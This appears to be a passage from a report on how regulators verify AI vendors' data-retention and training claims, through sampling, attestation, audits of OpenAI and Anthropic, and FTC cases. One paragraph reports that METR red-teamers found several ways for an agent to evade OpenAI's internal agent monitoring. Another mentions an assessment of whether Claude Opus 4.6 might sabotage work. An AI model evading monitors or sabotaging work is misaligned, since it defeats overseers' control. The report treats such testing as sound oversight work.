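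Suppose 1% of replies came from another model and the test detects every mismatch. As with deleted records, a random sample of 299 replies gives a 95% chance of finding at least one substitution, and a sample of 459 gives a 99% chance. On a service with a million replies a day, 299 is 0.03% of the daily total.

The overseer also needs to know how often an honest vendor's replies fail. If rounding alone causes one reply in 1,000 to fail, a sample of 299 replies has about a 26% chance of containing at least one false alarm. A single mismatch therefore justifies inspecting the server that produced it, but not accusing the vendor.

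A vendor could cheat by leaving substituted replies out of the records. The nightly hash shows only that the records have not changed since the vendor computed the hash. To check for missing records, the overseer can search for its own test requests or for replies that users have donated.

Re-running can also conflict with a promise to delete data, because the vendor has to keep the prompts until the overseer has drawn the sample. An overseer could limit the records to a few hours, keep them in an enclave, or use only test accounts.

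### Proving what a model was trained on

A similar method can test a vendor's account of how it trained a model. In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed that vendors keep a transcript containing the training data in the order it was used, the code and intermediate versions of the weights. If the vendor gives an overseer hashes of this material during training, it can't substitute a false transcript afterwards. The overseer later repeats the training for selected segments of the transcript and compares the resulting weights with the recorded ones, allowing for rounding differences.

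The starting weights need a check too. A vendor could train a model on customers' chats, use the result as the starting point and then keep an accurate transcript of everything that followed. To rule this out, the vendor can generate the starting weights from random numbers that it and the overseer have agreed on.

Sampling works less well for training than for replies, because a vendor can put all the forbidden data in one place. Suppose the transcript of a training run has 1,000 segments and the vendor used customers' chats in only one. An overseer who re-runs 10 random segments has a 1% chance of including that one, and would have to re-run 950 for a 95% chance.

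Choi and colleagues also proposed a test that needs less computation, in which the overseer checks whether each version of the weights has a lower loss on the data that the transcript lists as recently used. This can expose a vendor that lists data it did not use. It is less useful for finding a few unlisted chats, unless the overseer planted canaries to look for.

Zero-knowledge proofs of training would avoid the sampling and the need to show anyone the data. In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues produced one for an image classifier with 10 million weights. Proving each training step, which used 16 pictures, took about 15 minutes. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and frontier models have many thousands of times more weights.

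| Method | Claim proved | Trust still required | Cost | Readiness at frontier scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | This server is running a particular program | The chipmakers, whoever can touch the server, and whoever read the code | Special hardware and careful engineering, but little extra computing | In use for large commercial models |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a reply | A committed model produced this reply | That the regulator assessed the committed model | Up to 15 minutes for a 13-billion-weight model in 2024 | Far too slow for every reply, and unproven even for samples |
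| Re-running replies | Few of the recorded replies came from another model | That the records are complete and the trusted machine is sound | 299 re-runs to detect a 1% substitution rate, plus secure access to the weights | Technically feasible if the vendor cooperates |
| Re-running training | The listed data and code produced the weights in the checked segments | That the unchecked segments are honest | From a few segments to nearly the whole training run | Research stage |

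At present, a regulator who wants evidence about a frontier service can realistically ask for attestation and re-running. Attestation can restrict where prompts go, and re-running can show whether the stated model answered them.

### Why it is harder to prove that no other copy exists

A vendor can show that a computation took place by producing one valid proof, but to prove that no other copy of some data exists, it would have to account for every place where a copy could be. Even a complete examination of the original would not reveal whether copies exist, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged.

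In 2010 Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik described a narrower proof, which shows that a single small device has erased its memory. The checker sends enough random data to fill the memory, and the device has to use all of it to compute the right answer. If the device has no other storage and cannot get help from another machine, it has no room left for the old data. The proof does not rule out copies kept elsewhere, such as on a memory stick.

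Personal data often takes up very little space. Each of the mall's 5,061,324 embeddings contains 128 numbers. If each number takes four bytes, all the embeddings fit into about 2.6 gigabytes, which is less than many phone games. A 100-word chatbot prompt takes up less than a kilobyte.

Training raises the same problem, because a vendor might prove that its main model never saw customers' chats and still train a second model on them. Shavit suggested in 2023 that AI chips could regularly save samples of the weights they were working on, which would help inspectors account for large training runs. Such a system could easily miss a small model trained for a few hours on an ordinary graphics card.

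It is better to prevent copies. Suppose a phone encrypts a prompt so that only a key inside an enclave can decrypt it. If nobody can copy that key and the attested code cannot send the prompt out, the vendor's other machines never have a readable copy. The vendor's claim then covers one program and the hardware running it, which outsiders can examine, instead of every disk the vendor owns.

This works only for data that was inside the protected system from the beginning. If the insurer's contractor moved the chatbot into an enclave today, the attestation would provide no evidence about messages from the pilot. The regulator would still need interviews and a search of the old servers to check those.

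## How frontier AI companies have been checked so far

Few outsiders have been able to use these methods on a leading AI company. Canadian regulators investigated OpenAI for three years without examining its systems. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had eleven weeks' access to Anthropic's internal data, but Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the published report.

### The Canadian investigation of OpenAI

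Canada's federal privacy commissioner opened an investigation of ChatGPT in April 2023, after a complaint. The regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta joined in May, and the four published their findings on May 6, 2026.

Much of the evidence came from OpenAI. Its lawyers provided written statements that included the results of the company's internal tests, according to the joint report published by the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta. Investigators also interviewed several employees, and used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as ordinary customers between November 2023 and May 2024.

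The regulators also asked to examine OpenAI's systems, but the company refused, citing "security, confidentiality and operational considerations". Canadian officers could not enter its San Francisco headquarters on their own authority. OpenAI acknowledged that it collected and used personal information, so the regulators did not need access to establish that. But without access, they could not directly check how well the company had filtered its training data.

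The tests from customer accounts worked well for checking what customers see. Investigators found that ChatGPT warned users only once not to share sensitive information, and that people without an account saw the warning only after they had sent their first prompt. The tool for downloading your own data produced files so hard to read that the investigators could not tell whether anything was missing.

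These tests also covered only a limited period. In 2024 OpenAI gave people without accounts a way to keep their chats out of training. It later told the regulators that this option had been missing from the mobile website for a time, and that it had fixed the problem in November 2025. The tests ended in May 2024, so they could easily have missed this problem.

Follow-up questions were useful even without access. The regulators asked for any internal statistics on the accuracy of ChatGPT's output about people. OpenAI pointed to an outside study of how often chatbots make things up when summarizing a document, which is a different task. After more questions, it confirmed that it had never assessed the general accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 output about individuals.

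### What OpenAI said about retention

The table lists OpenAI's main statements about keeping and using data, with the support that the regulators had for each.

| OpenAI's statement | Support |
|---|---|
| It deletes a user's data or chats within 30 days after the user deletes the account or turns off chat history, with exceptions for fraud, legal and similar purposes | OpenAI's own account |
| It keeps conversations used for training for up to three years, after filtering out identifiers and separating them from accounts | OpenAI's own account |
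| It has no retention schedule for raw data from the web | OpenAI's own admission |
| It periodically reviews whether it still needs its training data | No internal policies or other corroboration |
| It has since adopted a formal retention policy and a schedule for customers' data | The regulators accepted that these exist, but could not inspect whether OpenAI follows them |
| It locks retired training data in an archive that few employees can open | OpenAI's own account, with a report on the controls to follow |
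| By default, it does not train on business customers' data | OpenAI's own account |

OpenAI's admission about web data is the most credible of these because it counted against OpenAI. The company said it kept the data for as long as needed to train new models, which sets no time limit.

The regulators wrote that, because OpenAI's formal policy was unfinished when they gathered evidence, they "were not able to effectively review its retention practices" for all the personal information it held. On the periodic reviews, they wrote that OpenAI "did not provide us with any corroborating evidence". The 30-day and three-year periods may well be accurate, but nobody outside the company searched a database to check them.

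After seeing the regulators' preliminary report, OpenAI described a new tool that masks names, phone numbers and other identifiers before training. After OpenAI trained the tool on a small part of a public benchmark, it caught 98% to 99% of identifiers in the company's own test on that benchmark. It might do worse on ordinary web pages. At 98%, 20 million of every billion identifiers would remain in the training set. The tool also does not shorten retention, because OpenAI keeps the unfiltered originals.

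By the time the findings came out, OpenAI had retired both models the regulators had tested. It said it had used the new safeguards in training its current models, which the regulators had not tested. The federal office therefore accepted the safeguards without seeing for itself how they worked.

### Why the regulators reached different conclusions

The federal office called the retention complaint "well-founded and conditionally resolved". This means that OpenAI had broken the law, but that its changes and commitments would fix the problem if it carried them out. OpenAI wanted to keep retired training data so that it could demonstrate the validity of past research. The federal office accepted that this might be reasonable for data that OpenAI collects lawfully in future, on four conditions:

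- OpenAI uses the retired data for nothing else.
- It separates the data from model development as soon as developers no longer need it.
- People keep their legal rights over any personal information in it.
- OpenAI regularly reconsiders whether it still needs each dataset.

OpenAI agreed to all four. The federal office said it was interpreting its law pragmatically, balancing people's privacy against companies' legitimate need for data.

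Quebec's law is stricter. A company must destroy or anonymize personal information once it has fulfilled the purpose for which it collected the information. OpenAI argued that keeping training data served the purpose it had disclosed to users, and that it told users the retention period if they asked. The regulator replied that OpenAI had to tell users specifically, when it collected their data, that it might keep the data as a historical reference. Otherwise, the regulator said, OpenAI should destroy or anonymize the data once it had served its purpose. The regulator therefore left the retention complaint unresolved.

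The regulators worked from the same evidence, so their disagreement was about the law. A vendor in OpenAI's position could not fairly cite "conditionally resolved" as proof that it deletes chats on time. Someone who reads only the summary could also miss the disagreement over retention, because the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* lists only consent as unresolved in Quebec, while the full findings list both consent and retention.

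OpenAI promised to report to the regulators by November 6, 2026 on its controls over retired data. It also promised quarterly reports with corroborating evidence until it has met all its commitments. These reports could supply some of the proof that was missing in May.

### METR's access to Anthropic

METR was checking a different kind of statement, Anthropic's public claim in August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The claim's accuracy matters because Anthropic treats a large enough speed-up as an early warning of danger.

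Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's access to Anthropic. Between August 12 and October 29, METR assigned the equivalent of two or three full-time employees to the work, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

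METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main estimate of the ratio was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, so the result remained uncertain even with access to the data.

METR also read a private version of Anthropic's August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in this version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two but said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97. The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure Anthropic was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed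 that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was low but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

A privacy regulator can use the same method. A vendor's internal retention schedule, or a draft of its letter to the regulator, may contain exceptions and doubts that somebody removed from the final version.

Readers cannot repeat this comparison for METR's assessment of Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that it omits "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it had kept the right to reveal whether they depended on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence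 it could and could not discuss.

Access had been narrower earlier in the year. Anthropic's February report on the same risk relied heavily on non-public evidence, and METR saw only some of it. In May METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse.

Outsiders have also tested a company's internal controls. METR reported in October 2026, in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, that two researchers had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid it, and OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. OpenAI refused the Canadian regulators access, but it has given outsiders deep access to at least one internal system. This weakens the argument that security rules out inspection, although a monitoring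 system raises different privacy problems from a database of customers' chats.

METR can review a company only when invited, and a company that dislikes a review need not invite it back. Regulators can insist on a review, and the AI Act now gives the European Commission the power to demand access that the Canadian regulators did not get. METR's advantage over regulators is that its staff know what to ask for, because they have run pilot risk assessments with five large developers.

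### How auditors can work inside a company

Companies have real reasons to limit auditors' access. A thief could steal an auditor's password and use it to reach the weights. A competitor could learn how a model was trained from a published report. An auditor who searches retained chats may read strangers' medical questions. An inspection can also slow down a service that millions of people use.

Each of these problems has a partial solution.

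| Company's concern | Possible arrangement | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights or data | The auditor works at the company, on a computer that can read records but not change or export them | The company controls the computer, so the auditor should check it against test accounts of their own |
| Trade secrets | The regulator gets a full report and the public a shorter one, with a list of what is missing | The public has to trust the regulator |
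| Users' privacy | The auditor searches by request number and learns only whether a copy exists | The search misses copies that no longer carry the number |
| Disruption | The auditor searches a recent copy of the database | The copy may be incomplete, so the auditor should compare its size with the original |

Restricted reports work best when whoever reads the full version is free to criticize the public one. In early 2026 Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR's review (2026) covered both Anthropic's argument and the redactions in the public version. The Canadian regulators also redacted two paragraphs about OpenAI's contracts with suppliers of training data from their published findings, but Quebec's regulator had seen a contract and could say that the terms had become more precise.

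A company under investigation should not have the final say on redactions. It would be fairer to require a written reason for each redaction and let the regulator or a court settle disputes. Regulators can usually report what a company retained without revealing many secrets. For example, "We found 12 prompts older than 30 days in an error log" reveals nothing about how to train a model.

### Four levels of assurance

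In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels for such audits in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The levels rate how much confidence a whole audit can give, whereas the six grades used earlier rate single pieces of evidence. The last column of the table below applies each level to a claim that a vendor deletes prompts.

| Level | Kind of audit | What it could verify about deletion |
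|---|---|---|
| 1 | A short audit of particular systems, with limited access and a good deal of reliance on the company's word | Test accounts and settings behave as described during the audit |
| 2 | A longer audit with more non-public information, covering the company's practices as well as its systems | The code, logs and stored data agree with the policy, if nobody is hiding a system |
| 3 | Continuing access, with stronger checks against deception | Deletion keeps working between visits, and hiding a copy would be difficult |
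| 4 | Continuous verification meant to withstand deliberate deception, strong enough to support a treaty | The company could not keep a secret copy even if it tried |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for all frontier companies and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The two highest levels need methods that are not ready. For deletion, level 4 may never be fully achievable, because nobody can examine every place that might hold a copy.

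METR's work at Anthropic was roughly a level 2 audit of one narrow question. The Canadian investigation covered many more questions but had less access than level 2 requires, despite its legal powers.

### A worked audit plan

Suppose a frontier vendor tells a regulator, "Business customers' prompts are deleted within 30 days and never used for training." The regulator can inspect the vendor's premises and wants something close to level 2.

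The regulator first settles the wording with the vendor. The 30 days start when a prompt arrives. "Prompts" includes uploaded files and anything computed from them, and "training" includes training safety classifiers as well as chatbots. The vendor lists two exceptions to deletion, for legal holds and for prompts flagged as abuse. If the vendor trains a classifier on the flagged prompts, the regulator knows before the audit begins that the second half of the vendor's statement is false. OpenAI's version of this claim includes the words "by default", which allow for customers who agree to training.

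The auditor will need:

- ordinary business and consumer accounts, opened without telling the vendor
- read-only access, at the vendor's offices, to every system that stores prompts
- billing records that list individual requests
- the code that copies or deletes prompts, and logs showing which programs read them
- records of every training run, and interviews with the engineers responsible.

#### The order of work

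1. **Day 0.** Before announcing the audit, the auditor sends 80 invented documents through the business accounts, ten by each of eight routes. The routes are API messages, the chat app, file uploads, batch jobs, failed requests, voice input, web search and the European servers. For the training test, the auditor also writes 100 pairs of reports, tosses a coin for each pair and sends one report from it. Another 100 pairs go through consumer accounts that allow training, as a control.
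2. **Day 10.** The regulator announces the audit and secures the settings, deletion code, access logs, legal holds and training records. It does not order the vendor to preserve customers' prompts, because that would stop the deletion it wants to test.
3. **Days 11 to 14.** The auditor interviews engineers, lists every storage system and compares the list with the vendor's storage bills. The auditor then searches for 40 of the invented documents, five from each route, to check that the search can find them. The vendor's staff now know about those 40 and could delete them by hand, so the auditor keeps the other 40 secret.
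4. **Day 32.** The auditor searches for the secret 40 everywhere, including in backups. Any that survive outside the agreed exceptions refute the first half of the claim.
5. **Days 32 to 40.** The auditor checks a random sample of real prompts that are between 31 days and a year old. The sample comes from the billing records, which still list a request after its text has gone.
6. **Days 32 to 60.** The auditor examines the training records, and searches the training files for the invented documents.
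7. **When the next model is ready.** The vendor measures the model's loss on all the paired reports while the auditor watches.

The regulator can complete the first step without the vendor's permission. It inspects before taking the large sample because a sample drawn from the wrong list of systems wastes time.

#### How many prompts to check

Forty documents are too few to catch occasional failures, so the auditor also checks real prompts, aiming for a 95% chance of detecting a 0.1% failure rate on each route.

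The search itself may be imperfect. The auditor tries it on 100 recent prompts per route that should still be in storage. If it finds all of them, it probably finds at least 97% of surviving copies, since a worse search would find all 100 less than 5% of the time. Allowing for this, the number to check is

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.001 × 0.97) ≈ 3,087

Rounding up to 3,100 prompts per route gives 24,800 across the eight routes. A script can look up the prompts by request number, so nobody has to read customers' messages.

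A single sample of 3,100 prompts from all the traffic would take less work but could miss a small route. If the European servers handled one prompt in 10,000 and never deleted any prompts, the sample would have only about a 27% chance of including any of theirs.

#### Checking the training claim

The access logs are the best place to start. If the vendor deletes every prompt within 30 days, any program that used one for training must have read or copied it before then. The auditor lists every program that read the stored prompts in the past year and asks what each one did. The program that answers customers and the abuse monitor both need to read them, but the vendor should have to explain any program that copies them to a research folder.

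The auditor then works backwards from the models. Records of computer use show which training runs took place, including small ones that the research team may have forgotten. For each run, the auditor traces the input files to their source. Checking a sample of runs is not enough to verify a claim that something never happened. If one of 4,000 runs used business prompts, a random check of 299 would have about a 7% chance of including it. The auditor should therefore check the sources of all 4,000 automatically and examine the unclear ones by hand.

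OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that searching its training data for one person's information is very difficult, partly because the data has no index and many people share a name. Searching for an invented document is easier, since its wording occurs nowhere else. The search still takes a lot of computing, so the auditor should start with the files that came from customers.

The training canaries come last because they take longest and may be inconclusive. If the vendor selects only 1% of the permitted consumer chats for training, it will include about one of the 100 control reports, which is too few to detect. A regulator that can run only one of these tests should choose the access logs.

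#### The doubt that would remain

If every test finds that the prompts were deleted, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that, in the systems searched, deletion fails for less than 0.1% of prompts on each route. On a route with 10 million prompts a month, nearly 10,000 a month could still go undeleted. If that is too many, the regulator can pay for a larger sample.

A bigger worry is that the vendor's list might leave out a system. Comparing the list with storage bills should reveal a forgotten database, but not a file on an engineer's laptop. An employee who knew about the audit could have deleted a file between day 10 and the search, although the secured access logs might show who had copied it. Attestation could reduce these doubts, but only for future prompts.

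"Never" is the hardest part of the claim to support. If the vendor has sold to businesses for four years but its access logs go back only one, the only evidence for the first three years is old training files and people's memories. The vendor could replace "never" with the date from which its records are complete, and customers from before that date would then know that nobody had been able to check the earlier period.

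## Writing the finding, ordering a remedy and checking again

By the end of an audit, a regulator usually has stronger evidence on some claims than on others. If it publishes a single verdict, readers can't tell which claims it tested. It is clearer to give each claim its own finding, in one of four standard wordings. For the insurer's accident chatbot, the findings might look like this:

| Claim | What the regulator did | Finding |
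|---|---|---|
| No batch job has contained customers' messages in the past 29 days | Found messages in the contractor's nightly batch jobs | Shown false |
| The contractor's error logs contain no messages | Sent invented names, caused errors and searched the logs, using a search that had found known examples | Supported by independent test |
| Every request since March 1 has used an account with zero data retention | Read a settings history that the contractor supplied | Consistent with the documents |
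| Nobody still has messages from the pilot | Nothing, because the old servers are gone | Not tested |

An inspection counts as an independent test here if the regulator chose what to search. A demonstration by the vendor is classed as documentary evidence. Each finding should give the date, the systems searched and the failure rate the test could have missed.

Regulators should avoid the phrase "no evidence of retention", because it could mean either that a thorough search found nothing or that nobody searched. They should also keep findings of fact separate from legal conclusions, such as "conditionally resolved", the Canadian outcome for OpenAI.

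### Who has to prove what

An untested claim is a bigger problem for a vendor in Europe than in the United States. Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires a company that decides how and why to use personal data to be able to demonstrate that it follows the law's principles, including keeping data no longer than necessary. If a regulator asks for proof of deletion and receives only a policy, it may be able to find a breach of the duty to demonstrate compliance without finding any old records. It still should not write that the deletion claim was "shown false". In the chatbot case, the duty would normally fall on the insurer, whose contract must require the contractor to supply the evidence.

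In the United States, the standard of proof the FTC has to meet depends on the type of case, as Gray (2018) explains in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*. In an ordinary deception case, or when a company breaks one of the FTC's own orders, the FTC has to show that its account is more likely than not to be true. For contempt of a federal court order, it needs "clear and convincing" evidence.

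The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to mislead anyone. It also treats a factual claim as deceptive if the company had no reasonable basis for it when it made the claim. A regulator can therefore ask what the vendor checked before publishing its statement. A vendor that checked nothing could lose even if the statement was true.

### How far one test should change the regulator's mind

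Suppose a regulator thinks, from experience with similar vendors, that there is a 20% chance that a deletion claim is false. It has a test that catches 60% of false claims and raises a false alarm on 5% of true ones. Out of 1,000 such claims, the results would be:

| | Alarm | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| True claims | 40 | 760 | 800 |

Of the 160 alarms, 120 concern false claims, so an alarm raises the chance that the claim is false from 20% to 75%. Of the 840 clean results, 80 concern false claims, so a clean result lowers the chance to about 9.5%.

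The 20% is a judgment, and others may start from a different figure. Someone who started at 50% would rise to about 92% after an alarm and fall to 30% after a clean result. The regulator should therefore publish the test's error rates so that readers can do this calculation.

A regulator that accused every vendor on a 75% chance would be wrong a quarter of the time. It should use the alarm as a reason to look for a surviving record, and write "shown false" only when it has found one.

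A second clean result helps if the second test can catch what the first one missed. If the tests' errors are independent, the second test would catch 48 of the 80 false claims that passed the first, leaving 32. It would also raise false alarms on 38 of the 760 true claims, leaving 722. A claim with two clean results would then have a 32 in 754 chance of being false, or about 4%.

But suppose the 80 vendors passed because they keep the data on a supplier's server, and both tests cover only the vendors' own machines. All 80 would pass every repeat of the search, and the chance would stay at about 10%. The regulator would learn more from a cruder check elsewhere, such as spending an hour reading the supplier's storage bills.

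### Correcting the statement and deleting the data

The mildest remedy is to make the vendor correct its statement. The regulator can check the correction by reading the new statement along with the help pages, the app and the sales contracts, where the old wording often remains. It then has to test the new statement, which may also be wrong.

Deletion is harder to check, as the FTC's 2023 case against Amazon illustrates. Amazon told users of its voice assistant, Alexa, that they could delete their voice recordings, each of which it stored as an audio file and a text transcript. According to the FTC, when users asked for deletion, Amazon erased files in some places but kept transcripts elsewhere, in a form it could use to develop products. The complaint also covered children's recordings. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles.

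Amazon had made a similar promise about location data, and again deleted it from only some places. It discovered this problem in early 2018 and took some corrective action in September 2019, but did not fully control the problem until early 2022 because its fixes were faulty. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million and to stop creating or improving products with data that customers had told it to delete.

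An investigator could have caught the transcript problem by speaking an invented sentence to a few Alexa devices, deleting the recordings, and then searching for the sentence in both text and audio. Earlier fixes were faulty, so there is good reason to repeat such a test after every repair. To check compliance with the ban on using deleted data, the regulator would also need access logs and training records.

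### Deleting models

Sometimes the vendor has already trained a model on data it should not have used. The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts but deleted none of them until at least October 2019. The company had also extracted millions of faces from users' photos to develop face recognition, which it sold to businesses.

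Under the settlement, announced in January 2021, Everalbum had to delete the photos from closed accounts within 30 days. It had 90 days to delete the face embeddings of users who had not consented to them, and any model developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric data. This went further than earlier settlements. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, pointed out that those had let Google, YouTube and Facebook keep technology improved with improperly obtained data.

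The FTC has used the remedy since, including against WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) in 2022 and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023. Rite Aid also had to tell outside companies to delete the images and any models they had made from them.

The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required Everalbum to prove deletion with a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. Although lying carries a serious penalty, this is still the company's own word. In its 2022 compliance report, the company, now called Paravision, said about deletion only that it had submitted the sworn statements on time. It added that the technology it was selling had not been trained on data from Ever. This is plausible, since Paravision told Biometric Update that it had released a replacement model without Ever data in September 2020, before the settlement.

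The FTC gave itself ways to check. For 20 years it can demand records on ten days' notice, interview employees who agree to talk, and pose as a customer. A regulator with similar powers could test a model deletion in three steps:

1. Before the deletion, run 50 test photographs through the old model and save the embeddings.
2. Afterwards, run the same photographs through the product on sale. Nearly identical embeddings would mean that the old model is still in use.
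3. Trace the new model back through its training records to its starting weights and data, in case the vendor built it from the old one.

A regulator that orders a whole model deleted doesn't have to judge whether unlearning worked. But it still can't rule out a hidden copy of the file, and should record whether one exists as "not tested".

### Why Facebook's outside assessments failed

A regulator that can't keep checking a company may order it to hire an outside assessor. The FTC did this to Facebook in 2012, after alleging that the company had shared information users had restricted. Facebook had to set up a privacy program and have an independent firm assess it every two years. It hired the accounting firm PwC to do the assessments.

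Facebook's management wrote the standard that PwC applied. In a letter to the FTC, Facebook (2018) described its program as "defined by nine assertions" and supported by 61 controls. PwC's job was to find evidence that the company was doing what management had asserted. A security expert quoted by Gray compares this kind of assessment to a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar. Gray argues that it rarely uncovers what a company has overlooked, which causes most privacy cases. She worked from heavily redacted reports, so PwC may have done more than she could see.

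The results support her argument. Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, collected data on up to 87 million Facebook users between 2014 and 2016, a period the assessments covered, according to EPIC's *FOIA Cases*. PwC's 2017 assessment still concluded that Facebook's controls were effective. By June 2019 the scandal was public and the FTC was investigating. PwC then reported that it could not complete its latest assessment but would have found that the controls were not effective enough, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*.

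Assessors also have a financial reason to be lenient, because the company they assess may hire them for other work. A commissioner makes this point about PwC and Facebook in a statement in the FTC's *Stryker and Wright Medical; Analysis of Consent Orders To Aid Public Comment* (2020). The commissioner could not identify any recent case in which a monitor had found a material violation of an order.

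In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept stricter terms. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) changed the assessments in several ways:

- No finding may rely primarily on management's assertions.
- The assessor must identify the documents, samples, tests and interviews it used, and explain why they are sufficient.
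- The FTC can reject Facebook's choice of assessor, and Facebook can't remove one without the approval of independent directors.
- The assessor must give the FTC its working papers within ten days of a request, and can't withhold them as confidential.

The new assessor, Protiviti, was more critical. Its first report found that the foundations of a privacy program were in place, but that "gaps and weaknesses" needed substantial further work. In 2023, the FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* relied on that report and on the FTC's own investigation. Facebook had told users that apps they had not opened for 90 days would stop receiving their data, but some apps continued to receive it. The FTC proposed barring the company, by then called Meta, from releasing new products until an assessor confirmed that its privacy program had no material gaps.

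In *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023), Meta objected that the assessment covered only the first six months of a 20-year agreement. That is a fair argument against a drastic remedy, since a new program is bound to have gaps. But an outside assessor had finally reported some, and the public still can't judge how serious they were because, according to MLex, Facebook and the FTC redacted the details.

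Enforcement has been slow. The FTC rejected some of Meta's legal objections in January 2025. In November 2026 Meta's lawyer was still arguing that the federal court, not the FTC, had authority over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

Companies can also mislead people about the checks themselves. In September 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had willfully lied on 26 occasions. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reported that some of the lies concerned its outside investigation of app developers after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) reported that a judge later ordered Meta to pay the state $25 billion.

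If a regulator ordered an outside assessment of the insurer's contractor, "Try to find a customer's message that the contractor should have deleted" would be a better instruction to the assessor than "Confirm that there is a deletion policy." The regulator should choose the assessor and receive the report directly, even if the contractor pays.

### When a finding expires

A finding describes a system on the day of the test, and some changes should trigger a new check immediately.

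| Change | What may no longer hold | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Results of extraction, canary and bias tests | The new version's training records, then the same tests again |
| New contractor | The list of companies that hold the data | The route of one real request, and the new contractor's storage |
| New feature | Retention periods and zero data retention | Whether an invented record sent through the feature survives |
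| Legal hold | Deletion periods | The hold's scope and start date and, once it ends, whether the vendor has deleted the data |

Orders can require vendors to report such changes. If the law required Everalbum to keep data it was otherwise supposed to delete, the company had to identify the legal requirement, then swear within 30 days after the requirement ended that it had deleted the data. The 2019 order against Facebook requires the company to test its safeguards every year, and again within 30 days of resolving any incident in which an outside developer probably misused the data of 500 or more users.

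A finding also needs an end date, because regulators won't hear about every change. Take the deletion claim that had a 9.5% chance of being false after one clean result. Suppose that each month there is a 2% chance that some unnoticed change makes a true claim false, and that nobody fixes it. After six months, the chance that the claim is false is

1 − 0.905 × 0.98⁶ ≈ 20%

which is where the regulator started before the test. The 2% is only an illustration, and a vendor that changes its software every day might deserve a higher figure. On these numbers, the finding on the contractor's error logs could read: "Supported by independent test on May 4, 2026. Expires when the contractor changes how it logs errors, or on November 4, 2026, whichever comes first."
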